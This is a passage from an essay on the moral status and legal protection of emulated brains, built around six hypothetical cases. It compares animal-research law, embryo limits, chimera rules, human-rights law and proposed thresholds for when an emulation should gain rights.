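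Farahany and Seth find no evidence that the mice can do anything other rodents can't. They think the mice may experience nothing, because activity in the grafts resembles that of a human foetus's cortex midway through pregnancy. They consider consciousness plausible, however, if the mice have longer to develop. An animal whose cortex is more than nine-tenths human can therefore have roughly the abilities of a mouse, so the proportion of human tissue is a poor guide to moral status. A rule that protected Case F because a tenth of its neurons came from a person would have to protect these mice far more strongly.

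But the rodent results are only partly reassuring about emulations. Gene activity in the 2022 grafts was closest to that of a human fetus's brain late in pregnancy. The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas* explains that human cortical neurons take years to mature fully, while a mouse's take a few weeks. Rats don't live long enough to show what a fully mature human graft would do. Human circuits scanned from an adult would be mature on the first run. Engineers could keep changing their connections to the pig's brain until the combination worked, and some of the emulations that failed along the way might suffer.

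### Uncertain status

Philosophers were debating such animals well before these results. Robert Streiffer argued in 2005 that raising an animal's moral status need not wrong the animal. He objected that researchers would probably go on treating it like any other laboratory animal. DeGrazia thought the debate exposed a prejudice in favour of our own species. In his view, people who worry that a part-human animal might be close to a person should already worry about great apes, which come close without any human cells.

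In *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research*, Koplin (2022) examines two reasons the bioethicist Insoo Hyun has given for doubting that part-human animals would acquire human status. Hyun first argues that children develop self-consciousness only after years of attentive care, which laboratory animals don't get. Koplin replies that this reasoning would also excuse infanticide and some kinds of child neglect. Hyun also argues that even a fully human brain would not develop a normal human mind in a pig's body. Koplin responds with the case of a civil servant whose brain formed a thin layer around a large chamber of fluid and had lost at least half its normal volume. If a human mind can develop in such an unusual brain, an unusual body may not prevent it.

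Neither of Hyun's reasons helps much with Case F if its new circuits came from an adult. Those circuits developed in a person raised by other people, and engineers can give the emulation almost any virtual body.

Julian Koplin and Dominic Wilkinson wrote in 2019 about farming pigs with some human cells for transplant organs. They called the moral status of these pigs "doubly uncertain" because nobody knows exactly what abilities the pigs would have, and philosophers disagree about which abilities matter. They also observed that similar doubts apply to ordinary pigs, so anyone troubled by the part-human ones has a reason to reconsider eating pork. In *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*, Koplin and Savulescu (2019) argue that killing an animal with full moral status, or experimenting on it without its consent, would be morally equivalent to doing the same to a human. They would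 therefore rather overestimate an animal's status than underestimate it.

Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, objects that overestimating has a cost too, because patients lose the benefits of the research. He asks why even a very slight chance of higher status should be enough to stop an experiment. His comparison of the two errors can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that Case F has a higher status, *H* the harm of the experiment if it does, and *B* the benefit that would be lost by refusing. Refusing is better when

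*p* · *H* > *B*

With invented values of 1,000 for *H* and 50 for *B*, any probability above 5 per cent is enough to justify refusing. If *B* is 900 instead, the probability has to exceed 90 per cent. Someone who thinks no benefit can override a person's rights will reject this trade-off for a being that is definitely a person, but still has to decide how to act when nobody is sure whether the being is a person.

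Żuradzki is right that caution needs a justification, but caution with emulations often sacrifices little. *B* covers only the benefits that the laboratory can't get another way, and it might be able to answer the same question with an isolated circuit or an unenhanced pig emulation. The laboratory can also pause Case F while it looks for better evidence.

### Abilities that would earn Case F rights

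*The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* recommends assessing each of an altered animal's morally important capacities separately, and mentions a proposal to test for self-awareness with a mirror task. Passing that task would be weak evidence of self-awareness in Case F, because engineers could train a pig to respond to its virtual reflection. But assessing capacities separately suits an emulation that may have acquired its abilities independently of one another, and whose abilities may justify different protections.

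Case F should show that it understands what it is refusing before it gains the right to refuse an experiment. Its answer should stay the same when someone rewords the question but respond to changes that matter, such as a promise that the procedure won't hurt. If Case F also sees itself as lasting over time and cares what happens to it later, it should have a right not to be deleted for others' benefit. It might show this awareness and concern by giving up a treat today for something it wants next week, or by changing its plans when it learns that the laboratory will pause it on Thursday.

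Language alone is not enough, because a pig could ask for an apple without any idea that it will itself exist tomorrow. A pig might also make plans without being able to talk. Hyun would require a distinctly human form of self-consciousness, which he thinks probably depends on language. Koplin asks whether this is too demanding, since some philosophers give great apes full moral status. Case F might meet even Hyun's standard with the right kind of language.

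If Case F passes both tests, a welfare code is no longer adequate. It plans like a child, and the law doesn't let laboratories use a child with that ability as they use pigs. It might still need a guardian for complicated decisions, such as whether to accept another edit, but its refusal of a painful experiment should be final. Farahany and Seth want work on part-human animals to proceed in stages, with checkpoints that researchers define beforehand. Case F's makers could pause to test the pig after each enlargement. They should write down in advance which results will give it rights, because once the project depends on using the pig, they will have a reason to overlook those results.

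### Does enhancement benefit the pig?

The futurist George Dvorsky supports "uplifting" animals, or making them more intelligent. Velcro City's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* objects that this judges animals by human values and treats great apes as inferior versions of people. In Futurismic's *Uplift ethics, round two*, Dvorsky replies that he doesn't necessarily want to make animals human, though he regards speech and complex language as important additions.

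A pig that lives well for a pig isn't badly off just because it can't talk, so nobody owes it enhancement. Enhancement might still benefit it, since language and planning could bring friendships, jokes and projects it would otherwise never have. But the same abilities create new ways to suffer. Koplin cites a 2013 study in which mice with human glia, the support cells of the brain, outperformed ordinary mice at learning, memory and fear conditioning, in which an animal learns to expect something unpleasant. In *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation*, mice with human grafts startled more strongly at a sound they had learned to fear. Neither result shows that the mice were less happy overall. But a pig that remembers better and can plan may dread tomorrow's experiment, even if someone can now explain to it that the pain will be brief.

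Streiffer's objection applies here. Enhancement is more likely to benefit a pig that then has company, interesting things to do and a right to refuse than one that goes straight back into painful trials. Case F might later say it is glad of the change. That would be some evidence of a benefit, but engineers who can add language can also add contentment, so a guardian should check the record of edits before relying on it. The original pig also benefits only if it survives the process. Gradual enlargement probably preserves it, but suddenly adding a large human circuit might produce someone new.

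### Reversing the enhancement

Suppose the laboratory runs short of money and wants to turn Case F back into an ordinary pig. The closest thought experiment is McMahan's Superchimp, a chimpanzee that genetic engineers have given the mental and emotional abilities of a normal ten-year-old child. After it has used these abilities for some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. McMahan thinks the Superchimp is clearly unfortunate, as a human would be after a comparable loss.

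McMahan uses the example to argue against judging how well off a being is by what is possible with the abilities normal for its species. On that view, the damaged Superchimp is no worse off than any other chimpanzee. He adds that the view also implies something absurd: if Superchimps bred until they outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, the ordinary ones would become unfortunate without any change in their own lives. He suggests instead comparing a being's life with what would have been possible with the highest abilities it has had, or had the inborn potential to develop. He admits that he can't answer every objection to this proposal.

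A defender of the species view could say that the Superchimp has suffered a loss without ending up badly off, like a multimillionaire who loses a million dollars. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's framework already allows some comparisons with others, so it should also let species count when judging whether a being is deprived. That may be right, but the individual's past would still count too. The Superchimp's contentment doesn't settle the matter either. McMahan also imagines a stroke reducing Bertrand Russell to the mental life of a contented dog, and few people would deny that this harms him.

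Reversal would therefore seriously harm Case F, even if the resulting pig were happy. If Case F understands its future and wants to keep its abilities, forced reversal would take away much of what deletion would, so a right not to be deleted should also protect it from forced reversal. Reversing an edit before any new ability develops is different, as with the puppy Briefly, because the pig loses nothing it had.

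Case F might itself ask for the enhancement to be reversed. Its guardian should first find out why. If it is lonely or afraid of the experiments, the laboratory can give it company or stop the experiments. If it still wants to be an ordinary pig and understands what that means, it should be allowed to choose. Unless Case F objects, the laboratory should store a copy of its enhanced state in case the reversal causes unexpected suffering.

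If protection depends only on present capacities, the reversed pig goes back to being covered by a welfare code. It still has a stronger claim to regain its abilities than other pigs have to gain them. McMahan imagines two infants with the same severe limitations, one because of brain damage and the other from the start, when there are only enough resources to help one. He thinks repairing the damaged brain is more important than enlarging the other. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that reversed the pig in Case F against the pig's will should restore it before enhancing another.

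Any refusal the reversed pig made while it could understand the question should also still count, as a patient's earlier refusal of treatment can still bind doctors. Otherwise, whenever Case F refused an experiment, the laboratory could remove its ability to refuse and go ahead.

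## How does existing law grade protection?

A patient's refusal of treatment binds doctors because the law gives patients that power. No animal-research statute gives a pig a similar power, even a pig that could talk like Case F. These statutes protect some animals more than others, and the law on embryos depends on their stage of development. After birth, however, people's basic rights don't vary with their mental abilities.

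### Research animals in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers live non-human vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Legislators included cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can feel pain and distress. The directive also covers mammal foetuses in the last third of their normal development, when the risk of pain is higher. A mouse pregnancy lasts about 20 days, so protection begins roughly a week before birth. The directive also covers work on a younger foetus if the researchers will let it live into the last third and the work is likely to make it suffer later. A similar rule for emulations would cover editing a stored brain model if the edit was likely to cause pain once the model ran.

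An experiment counts as a "procedure" only if it may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a skilled vet does when inserting a needle. The authorities then put each procedure into one of four classes:

| Class | What the animal is likely to go through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | General anaesthesia throughout, without waking again | An operation after which staff kill the animal before it wakes |
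| Mild | Brief, mild pain or distress | Less than a day without food for an adult rat |
| Moderate | Brief, moderate pain or distress, or mild pain or distress that lasts | Surgery under anaesthesia, with pain relief afterwards |
| Severe | Severe pain or distress, or moderate pain or distress that lasts | Electric shocks that the animal can't escape |

There is also an upper limit, which bars researchers from causing severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve. A member state can provisionally allow such suffering for exceptional scientific reasons, but the European Commission must then authorise the exception or have it withdrawn.

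The same four classes apply to mice and monkeys, although species can affect how authorities classify a procedure. Other rules depend more directly on species. When several methods would give satisfactory results, researchers must favour the one that uses the fewest animals, causes the least suffering and involves animals with the lowest capacity to suffer. They may use monkeys only for certain purposes, such as basic research or work on life-threatening or debilitating human diseases, and only if no other species would do. They may not use great apes unless a member state invokes an emergency clause, which requires the Commission's approval and covers only saving the species or responding to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease.

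The directive's preamble gives several reasons for treating primates differently: they are genetically close to humans, they have highly developed social skills, their needs are hard to meet in a laboratory, and the public is especially concerned about them. Some of these reasons can apply to an emulation when others don't. Case F may have better social skills than a chimpanzee without being closely related to humans, and the public may never hear of it.

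The directive regulates killing much less strictly than causing pain. Killing an animal solely to use its organs or tissues doesn't count as a procedure, though staff must still minimize the animal's suffering. If an animal is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain after an experiment, staff must kill it.

### Laboratory mice in the United States

Under the U.S. Animal Welfare Act, a laboratory hamster counts as an animal, but a mouse bred for research does not. The Act's definition of "animal", in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, names dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and lets the Secretary of Agriculture add other warm-blooded animals. It excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* if they were bred for research.

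The Secretary originally used a discretionary power to leave these species out of the regulations (Federal Register, 1999). In 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the statute. It also asked the National Research Council to report on what including them would involve, with estimates of the cost to laboratories and the extra money inspectors would need.

The exclusion would be hard to justify by the animals' capacities, since nobody has shown that a hamster suffers more than a rat. It also depends on why people bred the animal, which makes no difference to what the animal can feel. Laboratory mice do have some protection, because institutions that receive money from the US Public Health Service must follow its policy on vertebrate animals. But the policy is a condition of funding, so a privately funded company could avoid it.

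Case E is a copy of the kind of animal that the Act excludes, so anyone who wants to give it "the same protection as a laboratory mouse" has to say which country's law they mean.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law on embryos depends on their stage of development. Under the rules in the UK government's *Guidance on the use of Human Material in Animals* (2016), researchers need a licence to use human embryos, and the regulator must be satisfied that the work requires them. Researchers may not keep or use an embryo for more than 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a structure that forms early in a mammal's development and marks where the body's main axis will be. Time in storage doesn't count towards the 14 days.

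The limit comes from a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Its members thought a human embryo deserved some protection, but less than a child or an adult. Before the primitive streak appears, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as one particular individual. It also has no nervous system and so cannot feel pain.

The Warnock committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage is decisive, but it wanted a precise limit on embryo research, partly to reassure the public. Warnock later stressed the practical advantage of the 14-day limit, which is that anyone can count days. An inspector who finds a 15-day-old embryo doesn't have to debate its moral status with the scientist responsible.

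For decades the 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep human embryos alive in a dish for that long. It began to matter in 2016, when two teams kept some alive for 12 or 13 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped forbidding longer culture and recommended public discussion and case-by-case review instead. In 2024 the UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, proposed a 28-day limit, which would require Parliament to change the law.

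Supporters of extending the limit on embryo research want to study a period when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. One objection is that a limit does little good if people move it as soon as it gets in their way. An extension would also weaken one of the original reasons for the limit, the absence of a developing nervous system, because the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord forms during the fourth week. Even so, an embryo of that age almost certainly can't feel pain.

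The 14-day limit prevents a laboratory from growing an embryo into something that might have stronger claims to protection. It doesn't give the embryo a right to live, since a laboratory can comply by destroying it.

### Animals with human cells

In 2011, the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body that advises on medical research, examined research using animals with human genes or cells. Its working group wrote for the Progress Educational Trust that it had reviewed evidence for 18 months and commissioned a public dialogue. The group asked, among other things, how far researchers could replace the brain cells of rodents or primates with human ones to study treatments for conditions such as stroke.

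The Academy proposed three categories. Category 1 covers the great majority of experiments, such as growing human cancer cells in mice, which need only follow the ordinary rules for animal research. Category 2 experiments may go ahead if their benefits justify the harm and a national expert body has examined them. They include adding human cells to monkeys, changing an animal's appearance or behaviour in distinctively human ways, and altering its brain so substantially that it might work in a more human-like way, "particularly in large animals". Category 3 covers a few experiments that the Academy thought should not be licensed for now, such as putting enough human neurons into a monkey or ape to risk human-like behaviour.

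Ministers and regulators accepted the recommendations. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Government adopts Academy recommendations*, the Home Office guidance adopted the categories and assigned expert review to an existing committee, the Animals in Science Committee. The guidance is less strict about Category 3 than the Academy's wording might suggest. It commits regulators to always examining such projects in detail and seeking the committee's advice, but that advice isn't binding.

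These categories come closer to Case F than anything else in current law. If Case F were a living pig with human neurons, the experiment that produced it would fall into Category 2, because pigs are large but aren't primates. The same experiment on a monkey might fall into Category 3. That difference is strange if both animals end up able to talk and plan. The Academy may have thought human-like behaviour was much more likely in a primate, which is a good reason for caution before an experiment but no longer applies once a pig can talk.

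The categories also classify experiments, not the resulting animals. They determine who must approve the work but give no new rights to an animal that turns out to have human-like abilities. A laboratory permitted to create a more human-like pig would still hold it under the statute that covers ordinary pigs.

### Human rights without a test of ability

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) declares that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) applies to every human being under 18, unless adulthood comes earlier under national law, and recognises that every child has an inherent right to life. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) reaffirms every human being's right to life and forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent. None of these documents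 requires a child or a disabled adult to pass a test of memory, language or self-awareness to qualify for these rights.

The law considers ability in deciding who may make certain choices. A four-year-old can't vote or consent to surgery, and in many countries a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't manage money. The disability convention calls on governments to help people make their own decisions rather than have others decide for them, though lawyers disagree about whether it rules out guardians. But a person who needs a guardian has the same right not to be killed as anyone else, and so did Anthony Bland, who had no awareness.

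Stage of development matters much more before birth than after. In English law, a child becomes a legal person when it is born alive, and abortion is lawful on broader grounds before 24 weeks of pregnancy than afterwards. So the law grades protection even for human beings, but it stops grading their basic rights at birth.

A case about an elephant brought a version of the argument from marginal cases before New York's highest court.

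### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, applied for a writ of habeas corpus on her behalf. Habeas corpus lets a court order a jailer to justify holding someone. The group argued that Happy was intelligent and autonomous enough to have a right to liberty, and asked the court to move her to a sanctuary. It didn't claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law. The zoo replied that she was neither illegally imprisoned nor a person, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022).

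In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the court ruled five to two against Happy, an elephant. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent but said that an animal's intelligence or autonomy does not determine whether habeas corpus applies. She wrote that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". She added that legal personhood is often tied to the ability to bear duties, which humans have as a species and other animals lack, both individually and collectively.

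This reasoning covers infants and incapacitated adults because of their species, much like Carl Cohen's reply to the argument from marginal cases. The reasoning is open to James Rachels's objection that an individual's own abilities should count. DiFiore also criticised one of the dissenters for seeming to propose a test of "functional intelligence" for animals, when everyone agrees that courts can't use such a test for humans.

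Judge Rowan Wilson argued in dissent that if only beings that can bear duties may have rights, nobody could explain why children and profoundly disabled adults have them. He rejected the reply that they have rights because they belong to the human species, since members of a species can't bind one another to a social contract without consent. In his view, society gives them rights because it wants to, and it can do the same for animals. He added that it has already done so in part, since a law against torturing dogs gives dogs a right not to be tortured.

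Wilson also relied on the history of habeas corpus. Courts had used it to free enslaved people, who were legally property, including eight people in New York in a case that reached the same court in 1860. They had also used it to transfer custody of children. The majority called the comparison with enslaved people and with abused women and children "odious". Both dissenters denied equating anyone with an elephant. They argued that courts had granted the writ to people who lacked full legal rights, so lacking those rights couldn't be a reason to refuse it.

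Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, called the majority's argument circular, because the court had to decide whether some animals have rights that the law should recognise, and the fact that the law recognises only human rights doesn't settle that. She would have given autonomous animals one right, to challenge a confinement that harms them, without putting elephants on an equal footing with people.

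The dissenters' criticism is strong as moral philosophy, but the majority makes a better case on practical grounds. It asked how courts would decide which species qualify, who could sue for them and which confinements are unjust, and it warned of disruption to farming, pet ownership and medical research. Wilson replied that hearing Happy's case would not guarantee her transfer or entitle any other kind of animal to bring a case. The majority still preferred to leave such a change to the legislature, and in December 2022 the court refused to rehear the case.

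The worry about disruption currently has less force for emulations. Millions of people own pets or work with farm animals, but no business yet depends on owning emulated pigs. Granting rights to Case F would disrupt much less now than after such an industry had developed.

Other American courts have since agreed with the majority. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs and held that habeas corpus doesn't extend to animals, however sophisticated they are. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition for a group of chimpanzees later that year.

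Judges elsewhere have sometimes gone further. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia and ordered her move to a sanctuary. In a 2020 ruling that Rivera quoted, the Islamabad High Court wrote that animals have natural rights, including a right to live in surroundings that meet their needs. In early 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held, in a case about a woolly monkey, that animals can have rights of their own and that the content of those rights should depend on the characteristics of each species. Ecuador's approach is a graded system of rights, although none of these rulings gives animals all the rights that humans have.

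### Does any of this law cover an emulation?

None of the laws described so far mentions emulations, and a judge would have to read their terms very broadly to include a running program. The European directive covers "live" animals, and the British statute on animal research covers living vertebrates. DiFiore wrote that extending legal personhood "beyond living humans" was not a matter for the courts.

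The law covers some of the work that leads to an emulation. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 regulates research on tissue from dead bodies and generally requires consent. It applies to material that includes human cells, so it would cover the slices of a donor's brain, but not the microscope images or the emulation that engineers build from them, which contain no cells. UK government guidance advises researchers to tell donors about any plan to put donated tissue into animals, because this is a significant step. Making a running copy of a donor's brain is surely at least as significant, but that advice concerns transfers of tissue and cells.

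Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for software. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and declare them nonsentient.

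An emulation of a human brain might not count as artificial intelligence under such laws. A lawyer for Case B could argue that its intelligence is human and only the hardware is artificial. The company that owned it would reply that the emulation is a program on a computer, and in Idaho or Utah the company could add that inanimate objects can't be persons either. The company would probably have the easier argument. A state that denies emulations personhood could still adopt a welfare code for them, just as New York protects elephants from cruelty without treating them as persons. The Ohio bill's declaration would create a different problem by settling in statute a question that depends on evidence.

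### The six cases under copied rules

Suppose a legislature extended the existing rules to emulations without changing them, and treated each emulation as if it were the living thing that engineers copied or altered. The six cases would then fall out like this:

| Rule | What it depends on | A: patch of human cortex | B: damaged adult | C and D: newborns | E: mouse | F: enhanced pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
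| EU directive | Species, stage of development, severity of harm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, as a pig |
| US Animal Welfare Act | Species, and why people breed or use the animal | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Excluded | Probably covered in medical research |
| 14-day limit | Stage of development | Not an embryo | Too old | Too old | Not human | Not human |
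| UK categories | Human material and its likely effects | Not an animal | Not an animal | Not an animal | No human material | Category 2 if it has human-derived circuits |
| Human rights | Human birth | No rights, as tissue | Full rights | Full rights | None | None |

Of these lines, human birth gives Cases B, C and D the most protection. A guardian wouldn't have to prove that Case B was more capable than a mouse, and Case C would have the same basic rights as Case D even though it can't develop. But Case F would have no rights, even if it verbally refuses an experiment.

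The British categories give an odd result for Case F as well. The project would need expert review if the pig's language came from a human donor's circuits, but the categories wouldn't apply if engineers had produced the same mind by enlarging and training the pig's own circuits, because it would contain no human material. The donor's consent is a reason for some extra rules in the first version, but it can't explain why the new abilities in the second should not be reviewed.

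The severity classes transfer best, because they depend mainly on what a being is likely to feel. A painful test on Case E could be classed as mild, moderate or severe, as it could be in a living mouse, and the upper limit would make as much sense. The classes could also apply to Case B when a repair involved pain.

Some of the directive's other rules would not work as intended for emulations. Researchers may normally use an animal again only if its earlier procedures were no worse than moderate and it has fully recovered. The operator of Case E could meet that condition by restoring a saved copy before every experiment, so that each run began with a healthy mouse. It could put a thousand copies through severe pain without reusing any of them. The duty to use as few animals as possible would apply only if the law counted each run as an animal. The duty to kill an animal that will remain in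 pain would also need changing, since an operator can pause an emulation or silence its pain circuits.

As the table shows, the 14-day limit would cover none of the six. A legislature might instead allow any new emulation to run for up to 14 days. An emulation running at 1/120th of natural speed, the speed the Fudan simulation reached, would have less than three hours of experience in that time. One running 100 times faster than a brain would have almost four years, long enough for Case D to learn to talk. A limit for emulations would therefore have to count simulated time, which an inspector could read from the computer's records.

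## Where could the line between a welfare code and rights be drawn?

Extending human-rights law unchanged to emulations would protect Cases B, C and D but not Case F, the enhanced pig. Rules written specifically for emulations could draw the line elsewhere, and there are at least six proposals for where. Here, an emulation that may be sentient but falls short of the line is covered by a welfare code, while one that reaches it has a right not to be deleted, or used in harmful research, for the benefit of others.

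### Anything scanned from a human brain

The simplest rule gives rights to every emulation that comes from a scan of human brain tissue. An inspector only has to look up where the scan came from. Case B, the damaged copy of an adult, doesn't have to pass a memory or language test, so a company gains nothing by damaging it further. Linssen and Koene think a faithful emulation of a human being could claim human rights and would be a person like any other, apart from the hardware. The origin rule gives the same protection to copies that aren't faithful.

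It also gives rights to Case A, the patch of visual cortex. Its makers couldn't delete it for others' benefit, although on most theories it experiences nothing. A model of one human neuron would get the same protection. Requiring 90 per cent of the brain's neurons would exclude Case A, but it would also exclude an emulation that lacked only the cerebellum, which helps to control movement and holds about four-fifths of a person's neurons. People born without a cerebellum are conscious and can talk. It would be better to require enough of a human brain for sentience to be possible, although the inspector would then need some knowledge of neuroscience as well as the paperwork.

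A more basic objection, from the Difference Test, is that origin doesn't seem to matter morally. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also suggests that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, regardless of how each came into existence. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* contains the same principle.

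Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the law may have overriding practical reasons to treat two beings of equal status differently. The origin rule could therefore be defended more modestly, as a legal shortcut. Human origin is easy to prove and is a good sign that an emulation may have more of a mind than its behaviour shows. But human origin shouldn't be the only way to obtain rights, because Case F might have the same abilities as a human child without containing any human tissue.

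### A threshold of capacities

Another rule gives rights to any emulation whose present mental capacities reach a set level. For example, the emulation might have to understand that it will exist in the future and care what happens to it then. Case F would probably qualify, however engineers produced its abilities. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that a threshold can also stop smarter beings from outranking people, if ordinary humans are already above the highest threshold.

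This rule disadvantages the human copies. Case B gets only a welfare code, as does Case C, the newborn that can't learn, because it never passes. Case D, the newborn that can learn, gets only a welfare code until it has grown enough to pass. A country that applied this rule to living people would take away babies' rights. The rule also depends on tests that can miss what they are meant to detect, as the tests of brain-injured patients often did. A company that wanted its emulations to fail could disable the relevant circuits before the test.

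Copying causes problems for a capacity threshold even when the beings involved clearly pass it. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a "fission-fusion monster", a machine with human-level abilities that can split and merge at will. On 1 November it splits into a million individuals, who each claim unemployment benefit. They all vote the next day, and on 3 November they merge back into one very rich individual whose candidate has won. The owner of Case F could do something similar with copies. This is a good reason not to base votes or payments on a capacity threshold alone, but it doesn't justify denying the copies protection from torture, since each of them could suffer.

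### The prospect of becoming a person

A third proposal is to give rights to any emulation that someone could repair or develop into a person. Case D qualifies from its first day. Case C qualifies if engineers know how to make its synapses change, and Case B if they can repair its damage. The proposal is attractive because these beings have a future to lose, even though they can't yet understand it.

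An engineer with good enough tools, however, could turn almost anything into a person, including Case E, the ordinary mouse. Bostrom and Shulman reply that the relevant kind of potential depends on more than technical feasibility. A large boulder wouldn't have it even if someone could convert the boulder into a superintelligence. It also matters what would happen by default, how likely a change is, and how close the being already is to the result. They suggest that a program has less potential if it needs an enormous increase in computing power than if it needs a small one, and the most if only an arbitrary limit holds it back.

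On this view, Case C has a lot of potential if someone only has to switch its learning back on, while Case E is closer to the boulder.

This keeps the rule from being absurd, but the rule is still unfair to Case B. Suppose two damaged emulations are in equal distress. One has a tracing error that engineers can correct from the original images, while the other lacks sections of brain that no longer exist. Under the rule, only the first has rights. Its laboratory could then remove those rights by destroying the images or, if real-world likelihood counts, by cancelling the repair budget. A right against a laboratory shouldn't depend on the laboratory's plans. The prospect of recovery is a better basis for a claim to repair, which reasonably ends when repair becomes impossible, but nobody should lose protection from painful experiments because they can't be repaired.

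### Assuming the mind of the original

Sandberg proposes that laboratories should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", as quoted by BioEdge, and treat it accordingly. They could do this before anyone has a settled theory of consciousness. He described the strategy to Live Science as "better safe than sorry". A laboratory running Case E would follow the standards for live mice, and might give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. He thinks it is better to assume that human emulations have feelings and rights, even if people doubt it.

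The presumption may be false. *Sims and Vulnerability* reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation that left out the chemistry could then reproduce the original's behavior perfectly and feel nothing. Sandberg can accept this, since he says only that an emulation *could* have the original's mental properties.

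It is harder to say how good a copy must be before the presumption applies. According to Linssen and Koene, a 2008 roadmap for the field covered eleven levels of detail, from one equation for a whole population of neurons to a model of individual molecules. The 2024 fly model is very simple, and few people would assume that it feels what a hungry fly feels, if a hungry fly feels anything.

The presumption could grow stronger as a model passes more tests of fidelity, such as predicting neural recordings that the modellers held back, a test Zanichelli and colleagues describe. But a model with a low score should still get pain relief, since even a poor copy may suffer.

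Sandberg's rule also doesn't specify what the "original" is, which is a problem for several of the six cases. Case A's original could be the patch of cortex, which probably had no experiences of its own, or the donor, who was a person. Case B's donor was healthy, so if its makers assumed that Case B had the donor's mind, they could accept its "yes" as valid consent to an experiment it didn't understand. In a remark about switching off emulations, also in BioEdge, Sandberg instead compares them with a "counterpart biological human". For Case B, that would be a patient with the same damage, who has full rights and probably a guardian.

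Case F has no such counterpart. Its original was an ordinary pig that couldn't speak or plan like a child, so a laboratory that followed the rule literally would ignore everything the enhancement added. Comparing Case F with an imaginary living pig that can talk doesn't help, because nobody has decided what such a pig would be owed. If some of Case F's circuits came from a human donor, it has two originals. The rule works well for faithful copies such as Cases D and E, but gives little guidance once engineers have altered the copy.

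### Not creating unclear cases

Schwitzgebel and Garza want people to consider avoiding the problem by creating only beings whose moral status is clear, one way or the other. They call this the Excluded Middle Policy. They imagine a machine that cries "ow!" when someone hits its toe and professes love for its friends, while the world's leading experts disagree about whether it feels anything. If people wrongly decide that such machines feel nothing, they may enslave and kill conscious beings without realising it. They may also sacrifice real human interests for nothing if they wrongly decide that the machines are conscious. In one example, a ship's passenger rescues a cute robot that is begging for help while a human stranger drowns.

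The policy is most convincing for beings that nobody needs to create, such as Case C or Case F. But it would forbid nearly all brain emulation beyond small parts like Case A if applied strictly. Experts disagree about whether any software can feel, so even a perfect copy of a healthy adult has an unclear status. The policy would also have to forbid attempts to emulate healthy adults because a failed attempt could produce Case B. Once Case B exists, the policy offers no guidance on how to treat it.

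Clarity may also never come. Schwitzgebel and Garza call for a good theory of consciousness, but Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone can settle whether software suffers. He told Live Science that "we have to build these systems" and ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. An emulation's answer wouldn't convince every sceptic, but he is probably right that some of the evidence can come only from running one. Bostrom and Shulman expect digital minds to reach the moral status of animals before that of humans, so developers may have to build unclear cases before they can build a clear one. They also warn that the most careful developers would achieve little by adopting rules so strict that they fell behind everyone else.

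Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a related policy that is easier to follow. They want designers to make artificial beings that provoke the reactions their moral status deserves. Giving Case A a face that winces would violate this policy, because visitors would pity something that probably feels nothing. Running Case B on a server with no face or voice would also violate it, because people would find Case B easy to ignore.

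### Tiers set by the strength of the evidence

Mikeda's framework of June 2026 replaces the single line with many. It distinguishes five features of a mind and sets three thresholds of evidence for each. In shortened form, the duties are:

| Feature | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having experiences at all | Record design decisions | Hold an ethical review; the other features now matter morally | Take full precautions |
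| Feelings that are good or bad | Avoid pointless unpleasant signals | Monitor welfare and minimise bad states | Promote welfare; justify any harmful use strongly |
| Awareness of its own thinking | Be open about what it can do | Tell it about significant changes | Seek something like consent before altering its mind |
| A life story | Consider continuity when updating it | Preserve its memory where feasible | Protect it strongly from termination and erasure |
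| Pursuit of goals | Record its goals | Respect them where this is safe | Do not interfere with it |

The advantage is that laboratories can act on partial evidence without first deciding whether a being is a person. Mikeda cites Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 as proof that precautionary reasoning can become law.

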